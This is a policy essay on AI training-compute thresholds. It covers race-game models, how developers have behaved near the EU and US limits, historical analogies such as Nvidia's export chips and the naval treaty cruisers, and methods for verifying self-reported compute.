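In Fudenberg and Koh's models, companies respond to each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, two companies keep scaling up their technology until each chooses to stop for good. Scaling risks a disaster that would end both companies' profits, and the risk disappears once both have stopped. When the risk is high enough relative to the profits, each company wants to stop if and only if the other does.

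If each company sees immediately when the other stops, neither will go past the point where it would stop if its rival already had. At that point, the percentage gain in profit from continuing equals the risk of disaster. If another month of development would raise profits by 2% and carry a 1% risk of disaster, a company will continue even though its rival has stopped. A published threshold set before this point would need a penalty, because companies wouldn't stop there voluntarily.

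If companies are slow enough to learn that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster occurs, because neither expects the other to stop in response soon enough. They may also do so if each strongly suspects that the other will never stop. Faster detection usually makes stopping easier, but Fudenberg and Koh find that it can backfire when trust is moderate, because a company that will quickly learn of its rival's stop is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

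*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a second model, in which companies can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and disaster is possible only while the leading company is ahead of safety research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developing at full speed adds 60 percentage points to the annual growth rate of a company's own profits and subtracts 40 from its rival's. If both race, both companies' profits grow at 20% a year. If safety research advances at half of full speed and both companies keep pace with it, their profits grow at 10% a year.

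Racing therefore adds 10 percentage points to both companies' growth. If the disaster risk from racing is below 10% a year, no equilibrium keeps both at the safe pace permanently. If the risk is above 30%, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. The 30% figure is what one company gains by racing while its rival's speed stays the same. Between 10% and 30%, the companies may do either, depending on what each expects of the other. A published compute threshold could help most in this range by giving both the same expectation. Each company would hold back because its rival would otherwise start racing again.

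Hidden progress weakens that threat. If companies see each other's models only on release, one of them can race unnoticed and build a lasting lead. With the numbers above, a disaster risk of 12% a year and a discount rate of 25%, restraint breaks down under Fudenberg and Koh's formula if models stay hidden for more than about eight months. At a risk of 15%, the limit is about 20 months. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the time models stay hidden, and Amodei calls them the key to verifying any promise to slow down in his September essay. Prompt public notice of a crossing could also help developers who are trying to stop together, but it may only alarm those who are not, so whether to publish depends on what the notice is for.

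### An illustration: two developers and a review

Older race models give developers a choice between developing safely and developing fast. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a developer who ignores safety moves faster but earns nothing if someone finds out. In *To regulate or not* (2019), such a developer risks a setback that wipes out its gains. The game below, an illustration in which all the numbers are invented, replaces the choice about safety with one about a compute threshold.

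In a simple game, two developers each train one model with a commercial life of 12 months. Each can train just below the threshold or well above it. A developer earns $10 million for every month its model is on sale. Whoever has the best model on sale earns another $20 million a month, which the developers split if their models are equally good. A model above the threshold is better, but it can't go on sale until a review ends. The game ignores training costs. The table gives each developer's earnings in millions of dollars.

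| Length of review | Both stay below | Only one crosses | Both cross | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 240 each | 330 for the one that crosses, 140 for the other | 220 each | Both cross |
| 3.5 months | 240 each | 255 for the one that crosses, 190 for the other | 170 each | One crosses |
| 6 months | 240 each | 180 for the one that crosses, 240 for the other | 120 each | Neither crosses |

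If the review takes one month, each developer does better by crossing the threshold, whatever the other does. Both cross, and each ends up with $20 million less than if both had stayed below it. If the review takes between three and four months, only one crosses, because the other earns more by selling a smaller model while its rival waits. If it takes longer than four months, neither crosses.

A larger prize makes crossing the threshold more attractive. If the prize rises from $20 million to $60 million a month, the review has to last just over five months to keep both developers below the threshold. If it falls to $10 million, three months are enough. A six-month review works for a prize of any size, because a developer that stays below the threshold then holds the prize for half the year. This works only if the review blocks all use of the model. If the developer can use the model for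 its own research during the review, the review may delay sales but not the prize that matters most.

If developers can cross the threshold in secret, and the review begins only when an inspector catches them, the review deters them only if its length multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds four months. At a 50% chance, the review has to last more than eight months. At 25%, even a review that takes up the model's whole commercial life isn't enough. A fine can make up the difference. With a six-month review, the fine would have to exceed $60 million at a 50% chance of detection and $300 million at 25%. California's SB 53 has a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation.

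In the game, the threshold can also become a target. If the law exempts models finished before a certain date, both developers cross the threshold before that date, even if a six-month review would have stopped them from crossing it later.

The threshold can become a stopping point if the developers fear what lies above it. Suppose they believe that if one or both cross, there is a 20% chance of a disaster that wipes out both companies' earnings. Without a review, crossing alone is worth $288 million on average, more than the $240 million each gets if both stay below, so both cross. A review of two and a half months lowers the value of crossing alone to $228 million, so each developer prefers to stay below as long as the other does. But a developer that expects the other to cross will still cross too. A review too short to deter anyone by itself can therefore make it possible for both to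 stay below, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

### A threshold that binds only one country

Suppose the two developers are in different countries, ignoring the risk of disaster. A five-month review that applies to both keeps both below the threshold, and each earns $240 million. If the review applies only in the first country, the foreign developer crosses the threshold whatever the regulated developer does. The regulated developer then earns $140 million by crossing and $120 million by staying below, so it crosses too, five months late. The rule therefore stops neither model, and the foreign developer takes the lead and earns $290 million.

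Many American politicians fear that slowing AI development would help China. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China. Anthropic, in a paper on two scenarios for 2028, argues that democracies must lead because the leaders can shape the rules that govern AI. It also warns that the race is much closer in model quality than in compute. If AI soon does most AI research, a country could turn a lead of a few months into one its rival can't close. The United States might then discover too late that it had slowed down too much.

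The argument that a domestic limit would also slow China depends on Chinese developers imitating domestic ones. Suppose the foreign developer in the game can build its larger model only by copying the regulated developer's. If the regulated developer stays below the threshold, the foreign developer can't cross it either, and each earns $240 million. The regulated developer would earn at most $210 million by crossing, so the rule keeps both below the threshold even though it applies in only one country.

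There is some evidence that Chinese laboratories depend on American models. Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate that they distil these models to stay close behind and make up for their shortage of compute. *America First* describes a tension between two popular claims, that China's progress comes from copying American models and that China would overtake the United States if American development slowed down. If the first claim is largely true, American limits might slow the whole field without a treaty. The essay presents this as speculation, however, and notes that Chinese laboratories have invented several techniques that American ones now use.

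Even a heavily dependent rival could eventually catch up and then continue alone. The AI Futures Project, for example, estimates that China would take about a year to catch up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leader sometimes slows down until the follower catches up, and then both keep to the safe pace. This depends on the follower slowing down once it has caught up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows temporarily against a rival that never does loses only about 1.5% of its total payoff, but it loses its entire lead.

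The effect of a limit also depends on what it restricts. Chinese companies learn mostly from models they can use, so delaying a release should slow them more than restricting what American companies do internally. SB 27's waiting period does the reverse, delaying a developer's own research but not its sales. A Chinese company with access to a new model could therefore use it to automate research before the model's developer does.

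The worry that safety rules would make America lose the race with China looks exaggerated for milder rules. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the effect of safety rules on the race is so small that even its direction is uncertain. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that China already requires companies to register and test models, and that its regulations have not dramatically slowed innovation. A review lasting a few weeks would therefore hardly put American companies at a unique disadvantage. This is little evidence about the effect of a long pause, which would delay them far more.

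For longer delays, supporters rely on the American compute advantage to regain any lost ground. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast from the same capability level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei also thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that the United States has other ways to restrain China.

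*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing leaves less time for safety research at every level of capability, so the winner would understand its own systems less well. How much this should count depends on how likely an AI takeover is. The more likely someone thinks it is, the less they will worry about losing the lead, because they will see little value in winning with a system nobody can control.

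### A threshold both countries can verify

A limit on both countries removes much of this dilemma, provided each can tell whether the other is complying. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working alongside staff in laboratories and data centres could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. If so, neither country could build the hidden lead that makes cheating worthwhile. The United States and China are far from such a system. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes steps by the White House towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline wouldn't let either country check the other's training runs.

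China would also have to want the agreement. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States will need the threat of throttling China's progress to get a mutual deal. But threats may deepen the mistrust. The Chinese experts Qi quotes in the *Global Times*, a state newspaper, already see the American debate about slowing down as an attempt to contain China. Amodei's plan to cooperate on safety while keeping export controls on chips will probably do little to change their minds.

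Different limits would favor different countries. Under a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP per training run, Chinese companies could eventually train models as large as any American one, though the United States would still have about nine times as much compute for running them. A cap of 15% on the share of compute used for research would preserve that nine-to-one advantage in research too. American negotiators therefore have a reason to prefer the cap, while Chinese negotiators have a reason to prefer the ceiling. The ceiling is probably also easier to verify, because inspectors would only have to look for very large runs, not decide which work counts as research.

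## What developers have done near published limits

There is little public evidence that AI developers have raced to reach a compute threshold, kept models just under one, or treated one as a shared stopping point. The largest training runs passed both 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP without any visible pause. But the published figures are too rough to rule out that some companies quietly trimmed a run to stay under a threshold. It is much easier to see how a chipmaker, employers, banks and navies responded to similar limits.

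### How to detect bunching

Economists look for bunching, an excess of cases just below a legal threshold, by comparing actual counts with those predicted by a smooth curve. Suppose a law applies to firms above a set size. Researchers sort firms into narrow size bands, fit a curve through the bands far from the threshold, and use it to predict the number of firms in the bands just below and just above. If the curve predicts 100 firms in each, but there are 130 just below the threshold and 70 just above, about 30 firms have probably stayed below it because of the law.

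A race to reach the threshold would produce an unusually large number of training runs just above it. If developers used the threshold as a stopping point, runs would cluster there and the size of the largest run would stop increasing. Clustering also has causes unrelated to the rule, such as rounding, so researchers check whether the pattern existed before the rule did.

The method needs accurate sizes, many cases and a reliable curve. Kumar and Manning found it unclear whether any standard distribution fits training compute, so even the curve would be partly a guess.

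### Models around 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI lists models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP and gives a compute estimate for 25 of them. The table sorts these 25 into bands, each twice as wide as the last.

| Estimated training compute | Models |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 9 |
| 2 to 4 × 10^25 | 10 |
| 4 to 8 × 10^25 | 4 |
| 8 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 | 1 |
| 1.6 to 3.2 × 10^26 | 0 |
| 3.2 to 6.4 × 10^26 | 1 |

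Six of the nine models in the lowest band are between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP: Inflection-2, Inflection-2.5, GLM-4, Mistral Large, Aramco Metabrain and Huawei's Pangu Ultra. If developers had been avoiding the EU's threshold, this band should contain few models. At first sight, the pattern looks more like developers racing to reach it.

The timing makes it unlikely that developers sized these training runs in response to the EU threshold. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. Inflection-2 had come out the month before, and four of the other models were out by the end of March 2024, so their developers had probably planned the runs before the EU settled on a threshold. Pangu Ultra came out in 2025, but Huawei had another motive, to show that its own Ascend chips could train a large model.

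One of the six, Inflection-2.5, may fall below the threshold. Inflection AI reported that it took 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI raised the estimate to 10^25 FLOP, assuming that the model had used at least as much compute as Inflection-2 because it performed better.

The list also leaves out models below the threshold, where any avoidance would show. Two that are known to be close are Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, at 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and Meta's video generator Movie Gen, at slightly under 10^25. Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B, at almost four times the threshold, a few months before Movie Gen, so it was evidently not keeping its models small to avoid the EU threshold. Extending the list to smaller models wouldn't fully solve the problem because, as Epoch AI notes, developers are less likely to document them publicly.

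### Why the estimates would hide bunching

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database of models, gives a 90% confidence range for each of the database's confidence labels. A "Confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "Speculative" one within a factor of about 31. The label depends on the least certain of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, so the compute is sometimes better known than the label suggests.

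The guide uses GPT-4 as its example of a speculative estimate because the model's compute figure relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and training time. A factor of 31 in either direction from 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP gives a range of 6.8 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which includes both the EU's threshold and California's. Estimates based on benchmark scores are usually more accurate, but their 90% range of error still runs from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 5.

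Suppose ten developers each cut a planned run to 9 × 10^24 FLOP to avoid the EU's duties, and outsiders could estimate all ten with the guide's best accuracy, a factor of 3. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the estimates would place about four of the models between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, three in the band just above the threshold, two lower down and one higher up. Nobody could identify the cluster at 9 × 10^24 FLOP from such estimates in a list of a few dozen models.

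Epoch AI records fine-tuning compute separately, while the EU counts it towards the threshold. Even with exact figures, a model could therefore be below 10^25 in Epoch AI's database but above it under EU law.

The European Commission could run a much better test, because providers of general-purpose models have to record training compute in their technical documentation and the Commission can ask to see it. Those figures may be off by 30%, but that is far smaller than an error of a factor of 3. The Commission would still need many models near the threshold before any pattern meant much.

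### Models around 10^26 FLOP

Too few models have been trained with close to 10^26 FLOP for any statistical test. Claude Opus 4 may be just above the threshold, but Epoch AI's estimate ranges from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok-3 was trained with about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which suggests that its developer was neither trying to stay below the threshold nor aiming only to reach it, since stopping at 10^26 would have saved most of the money.

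Estimates put GPT-5's training compute at or below 10^26 operations, even though OpenAI could afford a larger run. OpenAI's decision to concentrate on post-training is enough to explain this. GPT-5 is the model that looks most like an attempt to stay under the threshold, but no rule at 10^26 was in force when OpenAI released it in August 2025, after the executive order had ended and before SB 53 became law.

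The executive order set a lower reporting threshold for biological models. In June 2024, while the order was in force, the start-up EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, a model for designing proteins, and advertised that it had used more than 10^24 FLOP to train it, ten times that threshold. The duty to report evidently did not deter this developer from exceeding the threshold or publicizing how much compute it had used.

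### Less disclosure from the leaders

In 2020, OpenAI published GPT-3's training compute, about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the figure, along with the model's size and hardware, citing competition and safety. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) reports that, by September 2024, developers had not published compute figures for most well-known commercial models.

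*Data-Centric AI Governance* also assumes that open models have exact counts by definition, but its table lists an open Mistral model whose training details are not public. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can count its parameters, but not the tokens its developer trained it on.

Public data on training compute is least complete for the leading companies. None of the estimates that Epoch AI labels "high-precision" is for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Eight of the 33 models on its list have no compute figure, and all eight are from OpenAI or Google.

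Some smaller developers have started to publish more, and the EU's rules seem to be one reason. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's report on two language models, gives their training compute for each stage, calculated with the Commission's hardware method. The larger model took about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. According to the report, the total would have been only 7.1 × 10^23 even if every chip had run at full speed, so neither model comes close to the systemic-risk category.

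A model trained with a twentieth of the threshold compute gives no sign that its developer sized it to stay under the limit. The calculation does show how much a developer nearer the threshold might be able to lower its reported count. *Thomson* uses utilisation measured in training runs and gets a total 2.2 times what a flat assumption of 30% would have given. A developer that wanted a low count could have kept the 30% assumption, at least until someone asked for the measurements.

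### What developers have said

Inflection AI, then a chatbot maker, is the clearest example of a developer advertising that it had reached a round number. Its *Inflection-2* announced a model trained on 5,000 H100 chips for about 10^25 FLOP and placed it in the same "training compute class" as Google's PaLM 2 Large. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported on 22 November that the company considered it the best model in that class and second only to GPT-4 overall.

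When Inflection AI compared itself with Google, the American order was three weeks old and its threshold was ten times higher than the compute Inflection had used. In February 2025, xAI advertised Grok-3 as having ten times the compute of earlier leading models. These claims suggest that companies compete on scale and measure themselves against each other instead of against a legal threshold.

A training run can also end up near a threshold for ordinary commercial reasons. A developer has a limited number of chips and can spare them for a limited time. At 35% of their 16-bit peak speed, 5,000 H100s take about 67 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, which is a normal length for a training run. Meta's researchers began with a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 and used scaling laws to calculate a model size of about 402 billion parameters. Other developers choose a smaller model because it is cheaper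 to serve to customers.

No developer appears to have said publicly that it shrank, delayed or withheld a model because of a compute threshold. The nearest case is probably Meta's decision in July 2024 to withhold its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which could process images as well as text, from the EU. Meta blamed unpredictable European regulation, and the dispute was mainly about using Europeans' personal data for training. One of the withheld models had only 11 billion parameters and must have been trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP, while Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in Europe that same month, was far above that threshold.

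Compute thresholds did not prompt the delays of 2026. OpenAI paused work on Astra because of what the model could do, and Anthropic announced its six-week delay without any trigger.

Companies' silence is weak evidence that they haven't trained smaller models to escape regulation, because a company that did so would have little reason to disclose it. Still, few companies have had much reason to do it, since the American rules mostly require paperwork and the EU's heavier duties became enforceable only recently. A higher threshold, which France and Germany wanted, would also help their companies without making anyone train a smaller model. If California passed SB 27 with its exemption for models under 10^25 FLOP, large developers would have a much stronger reason to stay below that threshold.

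### Chips built for an export limit

The closest case of a company designing a product around a published number is in AI hardware. In October 2022, the US government restricted exports to China of chips that passed both of two limits. One was a performance score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The other was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips.

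Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second, so it reached both limits. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. The company said publicly that the A800 met the government's test and that nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit. Nvidia then made the same change to the much faster H100 and sold the result as the H800.

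| Chip | Limit it had to stay under | Nvidia's figure | Government's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 (2022) | 600 GB/s between chips | 400 GB/s | Restricted in October 2023 |
| H800 (2023) | 600 GB/s between chips | 400 GB/s | Restricted in October 2023 |
| H20 (2024) | Performance score of 2,400, where a lower tier of controls began | 2,368 | Licence required from April 2025; the government agreed to grant licences that summer |

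In October 2023, the government dropped the data-exchange test and restricted both chips based on performance alone. It also limited performance relative to a chip's area, to stop companies from avoiding the rule by using several small chips. Nvidia responded with the H20, which was 1.3% below the nearest limit. The H20 was slow at arithmetic, but its fast memory made it well suited to running trained models. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, had already warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around a cut-off to enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day," but the government took more than a year to restrict the H20.

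DeepSeek trained the base model behind R1 on 2,048 of the redesigned chips, called H800s, so a limit on one feature of a chip did not prevent a Chinese company from training a model close to the leading ones. A developer facing a limit on training compute could similarly focus on methods the limit doesn't cover, such as inference or distillation.

However, Nvidia's incentives to stay under the limit were far stronger than those current AI law gives developers. China had accounted for a fifth to a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and Nvidia could not sell a chip over the limit there without a licence, whereas developers can still sell a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in Europe. Nvidia also published its chips' specifications, so anyone could compare them with the limit. Outsiders can rarely make that comparison for a training run.

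### French firms with 49 employees

In France, a company with 50 employees has had to set up a works council, share profits with its staff and draw up a formal plan before large lay-offs, among other duties. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in *Why France Has So Many 49-Employee Companies* (2012) that France had 2.4 times as many companies with 49 employees as with 50.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, estimated the cost of these duties using data on French firms from 1995 to 2007. They fitted a model in which better managers run larger firms, and found that the duties would have to be equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour to produce the gap at 50 employees. They estimated the loss to the country at 3.4% of GDP if wages adjust only partly, and at 1.3% if wages can fall freely. These estimates depend largely on the model, but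 the gap is visible in the raw data.

False reporting may explain part of the gap. The gap is much smaller in payroll records than in the numbers firms declare on their tax returns, so some firms that declared 49 employees probably had more. The same could happen with training compute, because developers also count their own. A cluster of models just below 10^25 FLOP might mean that companies trained smaller models, or only that they chose assumptions about utilisation that kept their estimates under the limit.

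A French bakery chain can stay at 49 employees for decades and remain profitable, but an AI developer that stayed at 9 × 10^24 FLOP while the largest training runs kept growing would soon be far behind. Better methods would close some of the gap, but its rivals would have the same methods. Bunching by leading AI developers is therefore likely to be brief, while a company that sells small, cheap models could stay below a threshold much longer.

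### Banks under $50 billion

After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed tougher supervision on American banks with at least $50 billion in assets, including demanding stress tests and a requirement to plan for their own orderly failure. New York Community Bancorp openly managed its size to stay under this threshold. It ended 2014, 2016 and 2017 with between $48.6 billion and $49.1 billion in assets.

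In 2015, the bank instead agreed to buy a competitor, Astoria Financial. The purchase would have taken it far enough past $50 billion to spread the cost of the new rules over a larger business. The deal collapsed in December 2016, and the bank went back to staying below $50 billion. Congress raised the main threshold to $250 billion in May 2018, and by the end of that year the bank had $51.9 billion in assets.

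Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2023), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, used this kind of behaviour to check banks' complaints about regulation. If a rule is very expensive, many banks will give up a lot of growth to avoid it, which will badly distort the distribution of bank sizes. They estimated from the distortion around Dodd-Frank's thresholds that the rules were costly, but significantly less so than banks claimed.

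The same method would be useful for AI, where companies and legislators argue about how heavy the duties are with almost no data. It can't be used yet because AI developers file no public equivalent of banks' detailed quarterly accounts. Banks can also shrink a little by selling loans before a reporting date, but a developer can't remove compute from a trained model, so it has to decide before it crosses the threshold. Developers do seem likely to jump well past the threshold, as the bank attempted to do in 2015. A company that expects to cross anyway has little reason to stop just above it, since it will face the same duties at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP as at 5 × 10^25.

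### Cruisers of 10,000 tons

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a test case for whether a maximum becomes the standard. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed that no new cruiser could exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches, but they did not limit how many cruisers each country could build.

Before the treaty, the newest American cruisers displaced about 7,050 tons and carried 6-inch guns. Afterwards, all five navies built ships of roughly 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, which sailors called treaty cruisers. Each navy feared that its smaller ships would meet larger ones, and knew exactly how large those could be. American designers worried so much about exceeding the limit that their first two treaty cruisers, the *Pensacola* and *Salt Lake City*, came out about 900 tons under it.

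The treaty was not the only reason navies built cruisers of this size. Britain already had a few cruisers of about 9,750 tons, and the negotiators chose a limit that let it keep them. The United States and Japan wanted large ships in any case, because they expected to fight across the Pacific. Not every cruiser was built to the limit, as Britain later built two cheaper ones of about 8,300 tons with 8-inch guns. But five navies with such different needs seem unlikely to have settled on the same size without the treaty.

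This result depended on a limit that no one was allowed to exceed, whereas developers may exceed current compute thresholds. A ceiling on the compute used in a training run, such as the one in MIRI's draft treaty, would be much closer to the naval limit. Developers below the ceiling would have good reason to move up to it, and those above it would have to come down. They would then compete on whatever the ceiling did not restrict, including data, algorithms and the number of models.

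The next naval treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited the total tonnage of cruisers that the United States, Britain and Japan could each have, as well as the size of each ship. A country that built larger cruisers could therefore have fewer of them. The equivalent for AI would be a limit on a company's total research compute, which would remove the advantage of training many models at the per-model limit.

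A warship also takes years to build and serves for decades, so the 10,000-ton standard lasted, whereas an AI model is out of date within a year or so. But developers could be at least as tempted to cheat as navies were. Japan's *Myōkō* class came to about 11,000 tons and Italy's *Zara* class to more than that, although both governments declared 10,000. The British could see that one of the Italian ships, the *Gorizia*, was well over the limit only after an explosion damaged it in 1936 and it went into a British dock at Gibraltar for repairs.

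## Who checks the reported number

AI developers report their own training compute, just as Italy and Japan declared the tonnage of their own cruisers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed policy in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all three rely on these self-reported figures. None has an independent technical way to confirm that a figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every large training run. The EU can fine a provider for giving misleading information, but the threat of a fine deters only companies that think officials might find out.

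Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that an auditor has to establish both that a company used its known chips as it claims and that it has no hidden ones. Most available checks help with only one of these.

### The cluster threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s

Executive Order 14110 would have let officials compare developers' reports with the capacity of large computing clusters. Besides setting requirements for models above 10^26 operations, it required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. The order (Federal Register, 2023) provisionally defined a large cluster as machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter", linked by networking of over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. The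 machines had to be "transitively connected", so two machines linked only through a third still belonged to the same cluster.

At 40% utilisation, a cluster with a peak of 10^20 operations per second completes 4 × 10^19 per second and reaches 10^26 in about 29 days. A cluster half as fast needs 58 days and one a third as fast needs 87, but nobody had to report either one. The developer would still have had to report the model, but if it didn't, officials would have had no record of the cluster to make them suspicious.

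The order also didn't specify a number format, and a cluster's speed depends on the format used. Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic but only about 51,000 in 8-bit. The owner of 60,000 H100s could have used the 16-bit speed to claim the cluster was below the threshold.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a revised definition in the Federal Register (2024). It dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre, so it would have covered clusters spread over several buildings. It also raised the networking limit to 300 gigabits per second, which would have exempted clusters with slower links. The department excluded "sparsity", a technique that lets chip makers advertise higher speeds by skipping some of the arithmetic, but still did not specify a number format.

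Each quarterly report would have covered any such cluster or training run planned for the next six months, and companies would have had 30 days to answer the department's questions. The department thought at most 15 companies were above the thresholds. The Defense Production Act allows the government to inspect a company's records and premises, but the proposed rule relied on companies' answers and set up no inspections.

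### What outsiders can estimate

Researchers can estimate how many chips exist without any company's cooperation. Epoch AI starts with the revenue Nvidia reports from AI computing, divides it among chip models, and uses their estimated prices to work out how many Nvidia sold. It then compares the result with Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation through October 2025.

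Working out who uses the chips is harder. Epoch AI relies on company disclosures, media reports and analysts' estimates. Many developers rent chips, and some chip owners rent theirs to competitors, so ownership is a poor guide to use. Developers' publications add little information. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, a review of the platform's 4,000 most-downloaded models in May 2026, found that developers seldom disclose their training hardware.

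Even a perfect count of a developer's chips would show only what the developer could have trained. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s complete about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. Suppose the developer uses 10% of this for final training runs, roughly the share of research compute that OpenAI used for them in 2024. An outsider could not tell from the chip count whether the developer had trained one model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP or ten with 1.2 × 10^25 each.

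Outside estimates are more useful for finding hidden data centres. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 101,000 of them need about 70 megawatts, excluding cooling and other equipment. Ansari notes that infrared imaging can detect the heat from an undeclared site, and that inspectors can convert its energy use into a rough number of operations. But inspectors can't distinguish AI training from climate modelling or financial simulation from power use alone, and Ansari found no published study of how often this method produces false alarms.

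### What cloud providers can report

Cloud providers, which rent out chips, already record each customer's use for billing, and Ansari rates these records as usable for monitoring today. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, so a provider could alert the authorities when a customer had used half that many.

Chip-hours do not show what a customer was doing, but patterns in power use, network traffic and chip activity can help identify it. Classifiers trained on such patterns identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But if training jobs are rare, most of the jobs flagged can be false alarms. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are AI training, and the classifier is wrong 5% of the time about both kinds. It would flag 19 of the training jobs and 49 others. Ansari adds that nobody has systematically tested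 these classifiers on customers who disguise their work.

A customer could also divide a large run into smaller jobs, such as by training for a month with one provider and then moving the unfinished model to another. BLOOM, an open language model, took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Ansari cites a calculation that its developers could in theory have hidden the training as 58 jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, are fairly optimistic that cloud providers could detect this. But a provider can't see what its customer did elsewhere, so providers would have to share records.

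Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make American cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large models. The order's provisional definition covered only models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and were trained on a cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. A model trained for 58 days on a cluster half that size would therefore have fallen outside the definition, even if it took more than 10^26 operations.

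Cloud reports are also of limited use for some of the largest developers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI typically get their compute from their parent companies. A report on their training would come from the same corporate group as the developer's own figure. Anthropic rents some of its compute from Google, so a competitor would report on that compute.

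### What works now and what needs new chips

Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-based ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI computing, and rated how close each was to being ready for use. The table lists some that could help check a reported compute figure.

| Check | What it could establish | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' records | Chip-hours used by each customer | Usable now |
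| Physical inspection | Which chips are in a building | Usable now |
| Power monitoring | That a large computing site exists | Usable now for rough detection |
| Software location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Needs engineering but no fundamental research |
| Chip registry | Who is supposed to have each chip | Needs engineering but no fundamental research |
| Proof of training | That a declared run produced a particular model | Needs research |
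| Secure operation counter on each chip | How many operations the chip performed | Needs research |

A location check measures how quickly a chip answers coded messages from trusted servers. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer proves that the chip is near the server. By one estimate, a network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million over several years, and the H100 already has secure hardware that could support these checks. They would help inspectors find smuggled chips, but not determine what any chip was doing.

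Current chips can also count operations. The H100 has built-in counters for this, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and the chip's owner can access them through the firmware. The counts could support an honest company's report but would be weak evidence against a dishonest one.

Secure counters would need new chips. One design spreads about 10,000 tiny security circuits across each chip, taking up less than 1% of its area. Each circuit allows a limited amount of work and then needs fresh authorisation. Another design puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof case to monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development, and another 4 years before enough of the new chips are in use. If work had begun in April 2026, enough chips would be in use sometime between late 2031 and spring 2034. Inspectors would still need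 to add up the counts from thousands of chips and decide which operations belonged to which model.

A proof of training requires the developer to save copies of the model's weights at intervals and record the data used between them. An inspector picks a few intervals, repeats the training for those intervals and checks that the weights come out nearly the same. This could confirm that a declared run took place as described, but it couldn't reveal a second, undeclared run.

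Sensors outside the chip may be quicker to introduce. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) measured the electric current flowing into a chip while it was idle, answering queries or training. A detector fitted to only the idle and query-answering patterns flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, even when the operator used one of five methods to disguise it. It usually detected hidden training within seconds, but it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips would set off more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, although inspectors could ignore isolated ones because a large training run would trigger many detectors at once.

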